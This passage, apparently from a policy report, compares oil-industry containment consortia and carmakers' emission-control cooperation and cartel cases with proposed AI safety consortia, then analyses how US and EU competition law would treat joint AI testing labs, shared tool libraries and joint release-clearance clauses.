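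The four founders had announced their plan before the November notice, so the permit condition cannot explain why they started, although the suspension gave them a strong reason to reassure the government. The permit condition does explain why the other companies paid. Industry representatives told GAO that companies would make all the available equipment ready for use in another disaster like Deepwater Horizon. An operator could therefore have expected help without paying in advance, but it could not get a permit by relying on that expectation.

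### A second consortium

Members of HWCG, originally the Helix Well Containment Group, instead pay for contracts with ships that do ordinary offshore work until they are needed in an emergency. The group grew up around Helix Energy Solutions, whose ships had helped to contain BP's spill. In 2011 the head of Helix told the House Natural Resources Committee that 23 energy companies had joined and that more than 30 subcontractors were available to help.

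| | MWCC | HWCG |
|---|---|---|
| Members in early 2012 | 10, including some of the largest operators | 24, of various sizes |
| Presence in the deepwater Gulf | about 70% of wells drilled in 2007–2009 | about 80% of operators |
| Capping stacks | three | two |
| Other main equipment | its own dedicated system | mostly ships and services under contract |
| Access for non-members | a fee for each well | a fee |

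Some companies belong to both groups, but the figures suggest that many smaller operators preferred HWCG. A company that drills an occasional well has little reason to buy a tenth of a billion-dollar system. HWCG also gives operators an alternative if MWCC charges too much. Having two sets of equipment costs the industry more, but the second is useful if the first is being repaired or is already at another well. According to BSEE, the agency that now enforces offshore safety rules, five capping stacks are available around the Gulf.

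Choice can also weaken safety if customers pick the cheapest system that the regulator will accept. GAO found in 2012 that Interior's reviewers judged whether parts of a plan were adequate using a one-page checklist that didn't define "adequate". Interior had tested containment in only two surprise drills by then. But the requirement also led operators to strengthen their well designs at least 12 times, after they used software from Interior to calculate whether a well would burst below the seabed when a capping stack closed it.

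Neither consortium inspects its members' drilling. The oil spill commission called the two groups "too new to judge" and urged the industry to create a separate safety institute that would audit companies, as INPO does. It wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards and also lobbied against regulation. One industry representative told the commission that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". INPO does not lobby for nuclear power. The standards body that AI developers are planning would face the same conflict of interest as the American Petroleum Institute if it also lobbied for them in Washington.

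### What would make AI developers pay

Nuclear owners paid for INPO because an accident at any plant would hurt them all and their insurer insisted on it. Oil companies also shared a damaged reputation, but the permit condition brought in operators that might otherwise have relied on others to help them after an accident. AI developers have weaker reasons to fear the effects of one another's accidents, and they face hardly any pressure from insurers or permit conditions.

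A catastrophe caused by one AI developer's model could lead governments to restrict all developers. But after a smaller accident, customers can move to a rival, which most electricity customers could not do after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Developers would also hesitate to share their safety grades with each other, because the results could reveal what an unreleased model can do. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) covers the whole industry because nobody can run a reactor without a licence, whereas a voluntary AI fund could leave out foreign developers and anyone who builds on a model whose weights are free to download.

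Insurance puts less pressure on AI developers because their accidents would mostly harm other people. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, so the owner wants insurance and will accept inspections to get it. A model that helped somebody make a weapon would leave its developer's data centres intact. The developer would need liability insurance only if it expected a court to hold it responsible, and harm that is hard to trace is hard to claim for in court. Even if victims could prove fault, a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so it has little reason to insure against larger losses.

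Compulsory catastrophe insurance, which Trout discussed in 2025, would change this. An insurer could require developers to take part in shared evaluations, as NEIL requires membership of INPO. The insurer could also read test results developers would never show one another. But it would have to set premiums with almost no record of past catastrophes, and it might focus more on the frequent small claims it could predict.

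A permit condition would probably be the strongest incentive, but developers need no permit to release a frontier model in the United States. Large customers could impose a similar condition without a law. For example, a government department or a bank might refuse to buy a model unless the developer had access to an agreed set of tests and could show the results. Somebody would then have to keep those tests up to date. The clean-up equipment oil companies bought in 1990 took two decades to become inadequate, but a test of hacking ability could be obsolete within months.

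## Carmakers' joint work on emission controls and the cases against it

INPO's members paid for a body that pushed them to run safer plants. Carmakers also worked together on equipment that cleans exhaust fumes, but competition authorities accused them of holding the technology back. The US Justice Department sued the American carmakers in 1969 and settled without a trial. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW in 2021. Both outcomes still allowed joint research. The authorities objected to terms that could turn a joint programme into an agreement to limit effort. SEMATECH's members may have spent less on their own research, but nothing suggests that they agreed to do so.

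### The American agreement of 1955

By the early 1950s it was clear that cars caused much of America's smog. A buyer who pays for a cleaner car gets hardly any of the benefit, because everyone shares the cleaner air. A carmaker therefore had little to gain from fitting pollution controls before its rivals did.

In July 1955 the carmakers agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another and to exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a federal judge's ruling on later lawsuits, the agreement also barred each company from publishing its development data or offering a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed.

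Suppose four carmakers could fit a new emission-control device in 1960, 1961, 1962 and 1964 respectively. If each decides for itself, the first cleaner cars go on sale in 1960, and regulators can ask the other three companies why their cars aren't as clean. If all four have to agree on a date, the slowest can make everyone wait until 1964. A company that dislikes the cost can also hold up the others.

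The Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors in January 1969, alleging a conspiracy that had begun in 1953, according to The Pop History Dig. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, summarises the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing emission-control equipment, and in buying patents on it from outsiders. If so, an inventor with a better device would have faced something close to a single buyer.

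States and cities filed their own suits, with more specific claims about controls on fumes from the crankcase, the casing around the engine's crankshaft. They said the companies could have fitted one ventilation system from the 1960 model year but waited until 1961 in California and 1963 elsewhere. They also alleged that a more complete version was possible for 1961 models, though it did not reach the whole country until the 1968 models.

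The companies replied that they would have had far more failures and frustrations working alone. Real called their joint efforts "less than spectacular" and noted that some companies had used the agreement for selfish aims. But the agreement had evidently not ended all disagreement about technology, since Chrysler had insisted on modifying engines when others favoured add-on devices.

No court decided whether the companies had caused the delays. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. Judge Real assumed that the companies had agreed to delay only so that he could decide what remedy the law could offer. He wrote that the patent-sharing agreement was not illegal in itself.

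### What the consent decree changed

The companies settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted nothing and paid no fine. Many states and cities wanted an admission of liability, which would have helped them win treble damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) upheld the settlement.

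The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the summary published with Curtis (1982), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*. In 1981 the Justice Department tried to let the decree lapse, but the judge, Jesse Curtis, ruled that it had skipped the required public explanation. He then approved a revised version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which ran for five more years. Its main terms were:

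- The companies could not agree to delay installing devices or to limit one another's choice of installation date.
- They could file joint statements with regulators, but could not agree to withhold individual ones.
- They could carry out joint research that was otherwise lawful.
- They had to send the Justice Department a copy of certain agreements, including any to restrict publicity about research or to assess outsiders' patents jointly.
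- They had to license the older patents covered by the 1955 agreement, free of royalties, to anyone who asked.

The trade association also had to give the Environmental Protection Agency technical reports from the joint programme's last two years. The list of these reports shows that the same programme can include both useful and risky exchanges. Many of the reports cover ways of measuring exhaust, including cross-checks between laboratories, much as AI developers might compare results on a shared evaluation. But on 17 December 1968 American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester also presented their planned emission controls for 1970 models, which let each company see whether any rival was about to do better.

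By 1973, lawyers for the states and cities conceded that the carmakers were "competing like crazy" on pollution controls. The decree may have helped, but Congress had also passed a much stricter Clean Air Act in 1970.

The states and cities still wanted the companies to fit controls to cars already on the road. Real dismissed more than 30 suits, reasoning that antitrust law exists to restore competition, not to clean the air. An appeals court had already rejected the plaintiffs' claims for damages. If AI developers jointly delayed a safeguard, the people harmed might face the same obstacle, even if they could prove the agreement.

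### The German agreement on AdBlue tanks

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which are poisonous. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can remove more of these gases, but the driver then has to refill the tank sooner or the carmaker has to fit a larger one, which adds weight and takes up boot space.

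On 25 June 2009, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small tanks that would hold enough AdBlue for 10,000 kilometres. They assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres, according to the Polish text of the European Commission's official summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021). For most carmakers, that meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres.

An agreement on tank size and range also limits how thoroughly cars can clean their exhaust. If a 10-litre tank has to last 10,000 kilometres, a car can use no more than 1 litre of cleaning fluid per 1,000 kilometres on average. A carmaker that wanted to use 1.5 litres would need a 15-litre tank, or its customers would have to refill after about 6,700 kilometres. The companies also exchanged figures for their models and signalled to one another that they would not clean exhaust better than the law required.

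The carmakers never carried out the plan in full. The tanks they sold remained much larger than those they had discussed, and in October 2014 they accepted that they could not agree on a uniform size. BMW made this central to its defence. In the company statement *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, Rebstock says that the talks were meant to get the oil industry to build places to refill the tanks, that they were not secret, and that they did not influence BMW's products.

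The Commission nevertheless found an infringement "by object", meaning that the agreement was harmful enough by its nature that the Commission did not need to prove its effects. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that failing to carry out such an agreement is therefore no defence. The Commission also did not need to find price fixing, because the EU treaty separately prohibits agreements that limit technical development. A carmaker that knows its rivals will stop at the legal minimum has less reason to go beyond it. The carmakers argued that their technical meetings had nothing to do with competition. According to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, the Commission answered that they advertised environmental performance and that their own documents showed they considered refilling important to customers.

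The European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced all the fines by 20 percent because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on limits to technical development. According to WHDH's *Volkswagen and BMW fined $1 billion for running emissions cartel*, Volkswagen complained that the decision broke new legal ground. The Commission did not decide whether the cars met emission limits, and it found no sign that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software some carmakers used to cheat emission tests.

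### Why companies might agree to do less

In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the harm such an agreement could have done to the public. They combined data on cars sold in seven European countries from 2007 to 2018 with road tests. They calculated that the average AdBlue tank, at about 16 litres, was roughly 13 litres too small for a car to meet the legal emission limit on the road. More than 70 percent of the diesel models they examined broke the limit, and average emissions were three times the legal level.

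A company takes less risk breaking a rule with other companies than breaking it alone. The companies share the blame, none has much reason to report the others, and a regulator that compares their products sees nothing unusual. AI developers that all ran equally weak safety tests would have the same protection.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the agreement cost society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion, even after counting higher profits for carmakers and cheaper, roomier cars for buyers. The range is wide partly because nobody knows whether, without the agreement, the whole industry would have obeyed the limit or broken it anyway. Carmakers outside the agreement also fitted AdBlue tanks that were too small, and members' cars approved under the old laboratory test used only about 8 percent less AdBlue relative to fuel than other companies' cars. Weak enforcement therefore probably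 explains some of the pollution. The agreement could still have added to it by giving outsiders a low standard to follow.

The three companies had cooperated on research for years, so if one had fitted larger tanks, the others could have punished it by excluding it from later projects. Alé-Chilet and colleagues do not show that this happened. But an AI safety consortium would have the same power over any member that depended on its tools, and could use it against a developer that wanted to do more on safety than the rest.

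### The cooperation that the Commission accepted

The European Commission's competition department also sent the carmakers a letter (*Case AT.40178*, 2021) listing eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further.

| Joint activity | Why the department accepted it |
|---|---|
| Developing a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each carmaker added its own data for each model |
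| Concentrating joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each could still develop and sell other technology |
| Standardising the tank's filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Writing specifications for SCR parts | They set minimum quality, and each carmaker could demand more |
| Discussing quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could make one fluid for every car |
| Discussing warnings to refill | Customers did not seem to choose cars by their warning systems |
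| Discussing places to refill | Cars needed them, provided that companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| Preparing a common position on future laws | It had to be limited to influencing legislation |

The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal Commission decision, but its reasons are more useful to a consortium than the fines. For example, BMW says the Commission originally accused the companies of developing the dosing software to restrict AdBlue use. The department eventually accepted a common platform because each company still decided how its own cars would use it.

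### Three clauses in an AI safety contract

A contract might require every member to run the consortium's test of hacking ability before releasing a model. This would resemble the carmakers' minimum specifications, as long as members could also run further tests and publish the results. A clause forbidding members to advertise any safety result outside the agreed set would be much riskier, because it would remove a commercial reason to do more.

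A minimum can also become a maximum without any change to the contract. If members promise to spend at least 5 percent of their computing on safety, and then tell one another at meetings that none plans to spend more, they would be doing much what the German carmakers did. To prevent this, the contract could require members to send their spending plans to an independent accountant, who would circulate only combined figures. However, developers may find it easier to hold back from a race if they know what their rivals are doing. Sharing the results of completed safety tests seems easier to defend than sharing future budgets or release plans.

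**Have members agreed when to introduce the results?** A clause that kept a new safeguard out of everyone's products until the board approved it would repeat the worst feature of the 1955 agreement. Each member should be free to use a safeguard as soon as it is ready. A short delay in publishing is easier to justify. If researchers find a way around every developer's safeguards, members might keep the details secret for 30 days while they fix their models, but no member should have to wait for the others before fixing its own. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model would delay a product rather than a safeguard, but it may still restrict output.

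If a consortium's contract lets only members use its tests, and customers or regulators later expect every developer to pass them, a startup without access may be unable to sell its model. The contract should therefore promise non-members access on reasonable terms. The free licences in the American decree were part of one settlement and do not oblige every consortium to give its work away. SEMATECH and the Structural Genomics Consortium both gave paying members a head start.

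Outsiders also need to be able to sell to members. If developers agreed to appraise outside interpretability tools jointly and not to buy them separately, a startup that might have had four customers would have only one.

The organisation that runs the meetings also has reason to check these clauses, because it can be fined too. In a later case, the Commission fined carmakers together with the industry association that had organised many of their contacts. Bird & Bird's *How could this happen* explains that helping companies to restrict competition is itself an infringement, although the Commission has rarely fined an association for it.

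## How competition law treats joint research

The cases against the carmakers left them free to do research together, and AI developers have much the same freedom. Suppose four frontier developers draw up a contract with these parts:

- a test laboratory, which all four fund, to develop evaluations and run them on members' models
- a library of interpretability tools that members build and use together
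- a secure facility where outside staff can examine unreleased models
- a joint-clearance clause, under which no member may release a model until a board representing all four has approved it

Under both American and European law, the laboratory, the library and the facility resemble ordinary joint research, but the joint-clearance clause looks like an agreement to restrict output, even if every member signs it for safety reasons.

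### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which eased the chipmakers' fear of antitrust suits, is still in force. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and to standards organisations in 2004.

The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture as a group of activities that two or more parties carry out for purposes such as systematically studying observable facts, developing basic engineering techniques, experimenting with prototypes, and exchanging and analyzing research information. The parties can set up facilities for the venture, keep its work confidential, and license the results.

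The Act grants no immunity, but it improves the members' position if someone sues. A court must apply the rule of reason rather than condemn the venture per se, and must consider competition in research as well as in products. A plaintiff who wins can recover actual damages, interest and legal costs, but not treble damages. The startup in the earlier example could collect its $50 million loss plus perhaps $10 million in interest, instead of $150 million. But antitrust plaintiffs can generally collect the full sum from any one of the companies responsible.

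The rule on legal fees gives members limited protection. A plaintiff who substantially wins recovers its fees, but a venture that wins recovers its own only if the claim, or the way the plaintiff pursued it, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. If a rival brings a reasonable case and loses, the members still have to pay their own lawyers.

The rule of reason and the fee provisions apply automatically, but the limit on damages does not. To get that limit, according to the Justice Department's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, members must notify the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They must name the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives. The department then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and keeps the rest of the filing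 confidential.

The limit takes effect when the notice appears in the Federal Register or 30 days after the agencies receive the filing, whichever comes first. For example, the Customer Experience Hub venture filed on 11 January 2024 and its notice appeared on 16 April, so its protection would have begun around 10 February under the 30-day rule. Publication does not mean that the agencies approve of the venture, and the Act bars either side in a lawsuit from using the agencies' handling of a notification to support its case.

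Members must file again when companies join or leave or the venture's activities change, because the limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of a notification. A consortium that changed direction as SEMATECH did in 1989, from running a shared factory to supporting suppliers, would risk treble damages for the new work if it relied on its original filing.

The Act's protection also depends on a contract. Felstead notes that the Act's definition of a joint venture seems broad enough to include informal cooperation, but that the rule-of-reason guarantee covers only a company "making or performing a contract" to carry out the venture. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) adds that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving security work, so notification is generally unavailable for it. This gap is serious for a researcher who wants to warn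 a rival about a newly discovered weakness, but it hardly matters for pooled investment, because companies that share costs need a contract anyway to settle who pays and who owns the results.

The 2004 extension helps AI developers less. It covers only standards organisations that are open and balanced, follow due process, allow appeals and decide by consensus, and it excludes the companies that take part in them. If the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning met these conditions, it could limit the damages it would owe. Developers that took part directly in developing an unlawful standard, and stood to benefit from it, could still owe treble damages.

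### What the Act leaves out

The Act lists conduct that does not count as part of a joint venture, regardless of the contract's terms. The table gives the exclusions most relevant to a safety consortium, with hypothetical examples.

| Excluded conduct | Example | Does the Act make an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information about costs, prices, marketing or distribution | Telling rivals when a model will launch | Yes, if the venture reasonably requires it |
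| Restricting or requiring the marketing or supply of a member's products | Joint clearance before release | Only for sharing the venture's output among members and licensing its inventions |
| Restricting or requiring members' other research | Making each member maintain its own safety budget | Only to prevent misuse of proprietary information |
| Requiring members to share inventions from outside the venture | Making members hand over interpretability tools they already own | Only to prevent misuse of proprietary information |
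| Dividing a market | One developer serving businesses and another serving consumers | No |
| Restricting or requiring production outside the venture | A joint limit on the models that members build | No |

Members can exchange some commercial information if their project needs it, but the Act makes no similar allowance for an agreement to hold back a product. A clause requiring joint clearance would fall outside the Act even if developers proved that such clearance was essential to their safety programme.

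Excluded conduct loses the Act's protection but may still be legal under ordinary antitrust law. The exclusions affect some clauses that would be good for safety, such as a requirement that members maintain their own safety budgets. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to that requirement, because it makes members do more research, but a plaintiff could seek treble damages. A rule requiring members to run the laboratory's tests before releasing a model might also fall outside the Act, because it places a condition on supplying the model.

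Good intentions matter even less when an agreement concerns prices. In Felstead's example, two developers agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can keep paying for safety research. A court could treat that as ordinary price fixing and condemn it per se. The developers can agree on their dues, but each has to decide alone whether to pass the cost on to customers.

Felstead would amend the Act to allow a development pause if it responded to a specific danger and was transparent, time-limited and open to review. The amendment would only bring the pause under the rule of reason and, if the developers notified the agencies, rule out treble damages. The developers would still have to show that the pause was reasonable in its effects on competition, and reducing the risk of catastrophe may not count as a competitive benefit.

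### The engineers who argued that competition was unsafe

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding on price would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

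The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether competitive bidding made buildings less safe. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Engineers who thought competition was dangerous in their profession could ask Congress for an exception.

Members of a jointly funded laboratory can argue that they get better tests for less money, an ordinary benefit of joint research, so they do not need the safety defence that failed for the engineers. The joint-clearance clause would need that defence, because its advantage is that dangerous models reach the market later or not at all. The members would be asking the court to accept less competition in exchange for less danger, much as the engineers did.

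Some antitrust specialists read the case this way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them whether agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. One replied that the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing other kinds of benefits against harm to competition, and warned that accepting safety as a justification could open the way for many other social goals to be used as justifications. Another noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restricted competition. Just Security also concludes that public safety arguments do badly under the rule of reason. Its writers helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have a reason to stress the gaps in existing law, but the engineers' case supports them on this point.

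Developers could still argue that safety is a competitive benefit. Customers may buy more AI services if they trust the models, and common tests could help them compare models. That argument is fairly strong for published tests, which give customers more information. It is much weaker for an agreement that keeps finished models from customers who want them, especially if most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers.

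### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also rely on the FTC and Justice Department's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000). Under the guidelines, which did not bind courts, the agencies would compare competition with and without an agreement and ask whether it made members better able to raise prices or to reduce output, quality or innovation. The agencies could apply the rule of reason even to a restriction that would normally be illegal per se, if it was reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits of a genuine joint project.

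The guidelines also set out two "safety zones", in which the agencies would not normally challenge an agreement. One covered competitors with a combined share of no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The other covered joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. FindLaw's *DOJ/FTC Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* adds that those running the other efforts needed the means and the incentive to do comparable work. A venture outside the 20 percent zone was not presumptively illegal. The agencies examined it under the rule of reason, according to Robins Kaplan's *Market Share Calculations Are A Starting Point, But Not A Litmus Test* (2016).

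Felstead thinks neither zone would have been much use to frontier developers. That is almost certainly right about the 20 percent limit, which the leading developers would exceed together, but it is less clear for the research zone. If six developers were capable of comparable work on interpretability, three could have pooled their research and left three independent efforts outside, but a fourth member would have taken the project out of the zone. The research zone therefore favoured a partial consortium, whereas a safety fund works best if every developer joins. Universities and non-profit testers might have counted as independent efforts for some evaluations, but probably not for work that requires access to a frontier model's internals.

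The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, after a 3–2 FTC vote. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the agencies considered them out of date on AI and on software that sets prices. The agencies also said the guidelines risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes". A statement by FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya lists court decisions the agencies cited that were made after the guidelines were issued, including a 2021 Supreme Court ruling on college sports.

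Withdrawing the guidelines did not change the law. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies warned against reading the withdrawal as a change in how they would examine collaborations. But companies lost a document their lawyers could cite when advising them that a project was safe.

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments by 24 April on new guidance. Omeed Assefi, the department's acting antitrust chief, said that replacing the guidelines was "key to promoting certainty". Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines and now chaired the FTC, accused the previous administration of acting "out of spite and resentment". Both agencies' leaders favoured a replacement, so the main uncertainty was what it would contain.

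Some respondents wanted more generous safety zones. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, asked for the 20 percent zone to be restored and a new 25 percent zone to be created for joint research. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, called the old research zone "comparatively narrow, static, and under-theorized". Several of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) also wanted safety zones back, one because clear thresholds make it easier to advise clients. A higher market-share limit alone would do little for the largest AI developers, who would gain more from a zone that covered particular activities, such as writing evaluations, regardless of the members' market share.

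The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, and no replacement had appeared by early December. Just Security reported in August that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security work. In November, most of the experts who answered the Chamber's question about AI opposed an exemption, and several said guidance would help.

### Asking the Justice Department first

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start a joint project. They describe their plans, and the department replies that it does not presently intend to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue. The FTC offers advisory opinions for a similar purpose.

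A favourable letter records the department's present intention, which can change. It does not grant immunity or bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and it covers only the conduct the companies described. If four developers received a favourable letter about their test laboratory and later added a joint clearance clause, the letter would not cover that clause.

Just Security reports that business reviews often take months, which is too slow when developers need to respond together to an urgent threat. The delay matters less for a jointly funded laboratory, because its members would need months anyway to agree on dues, hire staff and find premises, and they could make their contract conditional on a favourable answer.

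Felstead, writing in 2025, suggests another reason why frontier developers had not asked for a review. The department might decline to state its intentions, leaving them more uncertain and drawing attention to their plans. The department may have been more open by September 2026. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. A request for a review would have given enforcers that information.

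In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Felstead partly agrees and expects most joint testing and research would survive a challenge. They disagree more about how much a law that probably favours a cautious company should reassure it. For a laboratory with a written contract, a notification under the 1984 Act and a favourable review letter, the remaining legal risk seems small compared with the cost of running the laboratory.

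### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. The European Commission used it against Volkswagen and BMW. An agreement can escape the prohibition if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
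3. It contains no restriction that the benefit does not require.
4. It leaves substantial competition in the market.

Regulation 2023/1066 gives many joint research agreements an automatic exemption, so companies don't have to prove these points one by one. According to its introduction, which Felstead quotes, joint research is most likely to produce progress when companies contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Competitors qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent when they sign. The exemption then lasts for the whole research project, even if their share grows. If they also use the results jointly, it continues for seven years after the first resulting product goes on sale, and can last longer if their share stays low.

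Two developers with 10 and 8 percent of a market would qualify, but four with 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent would not. Whether a project qualifies depends heavily on which market the Commission considers. Developers that wrote evaluations together might argue that the relevant market was testing software, of which they sell almost none. That would be harder to argue for an interpretability library that also helped them improve their models, because the relevant market under the regulation includes the products that the research could improve or replace.

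Companies above the 25 percent limit may still be acting lawfully, but they have to assess their own agreement against the conditions in Article 101 and accept that the Commission may later disagree.

The regulation also requires that all parties have full access to the final results, for both further research and commercial use, though universities and specialist research firms can accept narrower rights. A consortium could still charge outsiders or make them wait, but it could not normally let one member use the shared library in products and restrict another to safety research. If members plan to use the results separately, each must also have access to any of the others' existing know-how that it needs to use the results. Owners can charge for this know-how, but not so much that they block access.

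A consortium that operates in both jurisdictions could face conflicting rules. The European exemption may require members to share tools they developed earlier, while the American Act generally does not protect a clause that forces them to. Members could limit the conflict by listing in their contract, at the start, the tools each agrees to contribute.

To keep the exemption, members cannot fix prices for outside customers or, with narrow exceptions for joint production and sales, limit their output. They also cannot stop one another from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint project has ended. A single clause that does any of these things removes the exemption from the whole agreement, including parts that would have been harmless alone. The American Act excludes only the offending activity and can still protect the rest of the venture.

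The European exemption protects developers below its market-share limit better than the American Act does, because it makes their agreement lawful, while the Act only reduces what they would pay if they lost in court. The largest developers may benefit more from the Act, because it has no market-share limit.

### Applying the rules to the four agreements

The American Act easily covers the laboratory as the study of observable facts and the exchange of research information. Felstead relies instead on the Act's phrase about the experimental "testing of models", but in 1984 Congress meant trial versions of machines. The Act also covers testing products, but only those the venture itself produces, which would exclude members' own commercial models. These details matter because a notification has to describe the venture accurately.

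Under the rule of reason, a court would ask whether the laboratory weakened competition between its members or shut out independent testers. The members would have a good defence if they remained free to run harder tests, publish their own results and buy tests from other suppliers. The same freedoms would help in Europe, where four leading developers would probably exceed the 25 percent limit and have to satisfy Article 101 directly. They could show that the laboratory promotes technical progress and that customers benefit from better information about the models they buy.

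A shared interpretability library raises more questions because it may improve products as well as safety. Both systems favour joint research partly because it leads to better products, so this is not in itself a legal objection. The risk comes from restrictions on what members do outside the project. A contract that barred them from developing rival interpretability tools would lose the American Act's protection unless the ban was needed to prevent misuse of proprietary information. European law would allow some limits on separate research in the same field during the project, but not afterwards.

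The secure facility is also ordinary joint research if members use it to study models. Its main risk is that an engineer who spends a week with a rival's unreleased model will learn roughly how capable it is and perhaps when it will launch. To limit this, the facility could employ its own staff, report detailed results only to the developer that owns the model, and give the other members findings that don't reveal commercial plans, such as a description of a newly discovered danger without the model's full scores.

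If the facility sold testing as a service, the American Act would treat it partly as a production venture. The limit on damages would then cover that service only if the main facilities were in the United States and any foreign member came from a country that treats American companies as favourably as its own in joint production. Courts could still judge a shared data centre in Britain under the rule of reason, but its members could face treble damages over the testing service.

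Joint clearance raises a different problem because it limits what members can sell. Suppose one developer finishes a model in March and its rivals expect to finish theirs in June. If the rivals sit on the clearance board, they can keep the first model off the market for three months and lose nothing. They may have real doubts about its safety, but an outsider could not easily tell caution from self-interest. Either way, customers would wait longer for the model, and the first developer would lose its lead.

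The laboratory could develop tests, run them and publish the results without any power over release. This weakens any argument by the members that the clause is a necessary part of the laboratory and so deserves the rule of reason. The clause would benefit safety by making the results more effective, but it would do so by preventing sales, and agreements that prevent sales receive the closest scrutiny under competition law.

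Felstead considers several ways to organise a pause, drawing on a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability test stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. If developers agreed to this directly, there is a considerable risk that the agreement would be held per se illegal, and a promise to pause only if others do the same might not count as a separate decision.

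In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same independent auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any participating developer's model has failed. Felstead suggests that the auditor's independence and objective tests could support an argument for the rule of reason. He compares the arrangement to industries in which competitors must cooperate for the product to exist. The comparison comes from a case about college football, in which teams need common rules to play one another. It does not fit AI well, because developers already sell models without joint clearance. An independent auditor would still make the agreement harder to abuse, since rivals could not delay a model merely to catch up. But separate contracts would not remove the restriction on output, because one developer's failed test would stop its competitors' work.

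European law would be at least as strict on joint clearance. Because the clause limits output, the whole contract, including the parts covering the laboratory and the library, would lose any automatic exemption. The members could try to justify the clause under the conditions in Article 101. Under Commission guidance from 2023, some benefits to the wider public can count if the affected customers share in them enough to make up for their losses. The members would still have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

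A less restrictive arrangement would have the laboratory give its results to the developer and publish a summary after a fixed period. Each developer would decide alone whether to release its model, knowing that customers and officials would soon see how the model had done. This would keep most of the benefit of shared testing but could not stop a developer willing to ignore a bad result. A law requiring developers to wait for clearance could stop such a developer, and Felstead notes that obeying such a law would not violate antitrust rules. Congress could also let developers agree on a delay among themselves, as a bill introduced in July 2026 would do for certain security risks.

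## What AI developers have pooled so far

Competition law allows AI developers to jointly fund tests and research, but so far they have pooled little money. Four of them set up a research fund that has about $12 million. Six pay dues to an industry body that passes warnings between them, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's models. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a bigger project, a standards authority that might run its own tests.

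### The AI Safety Fund

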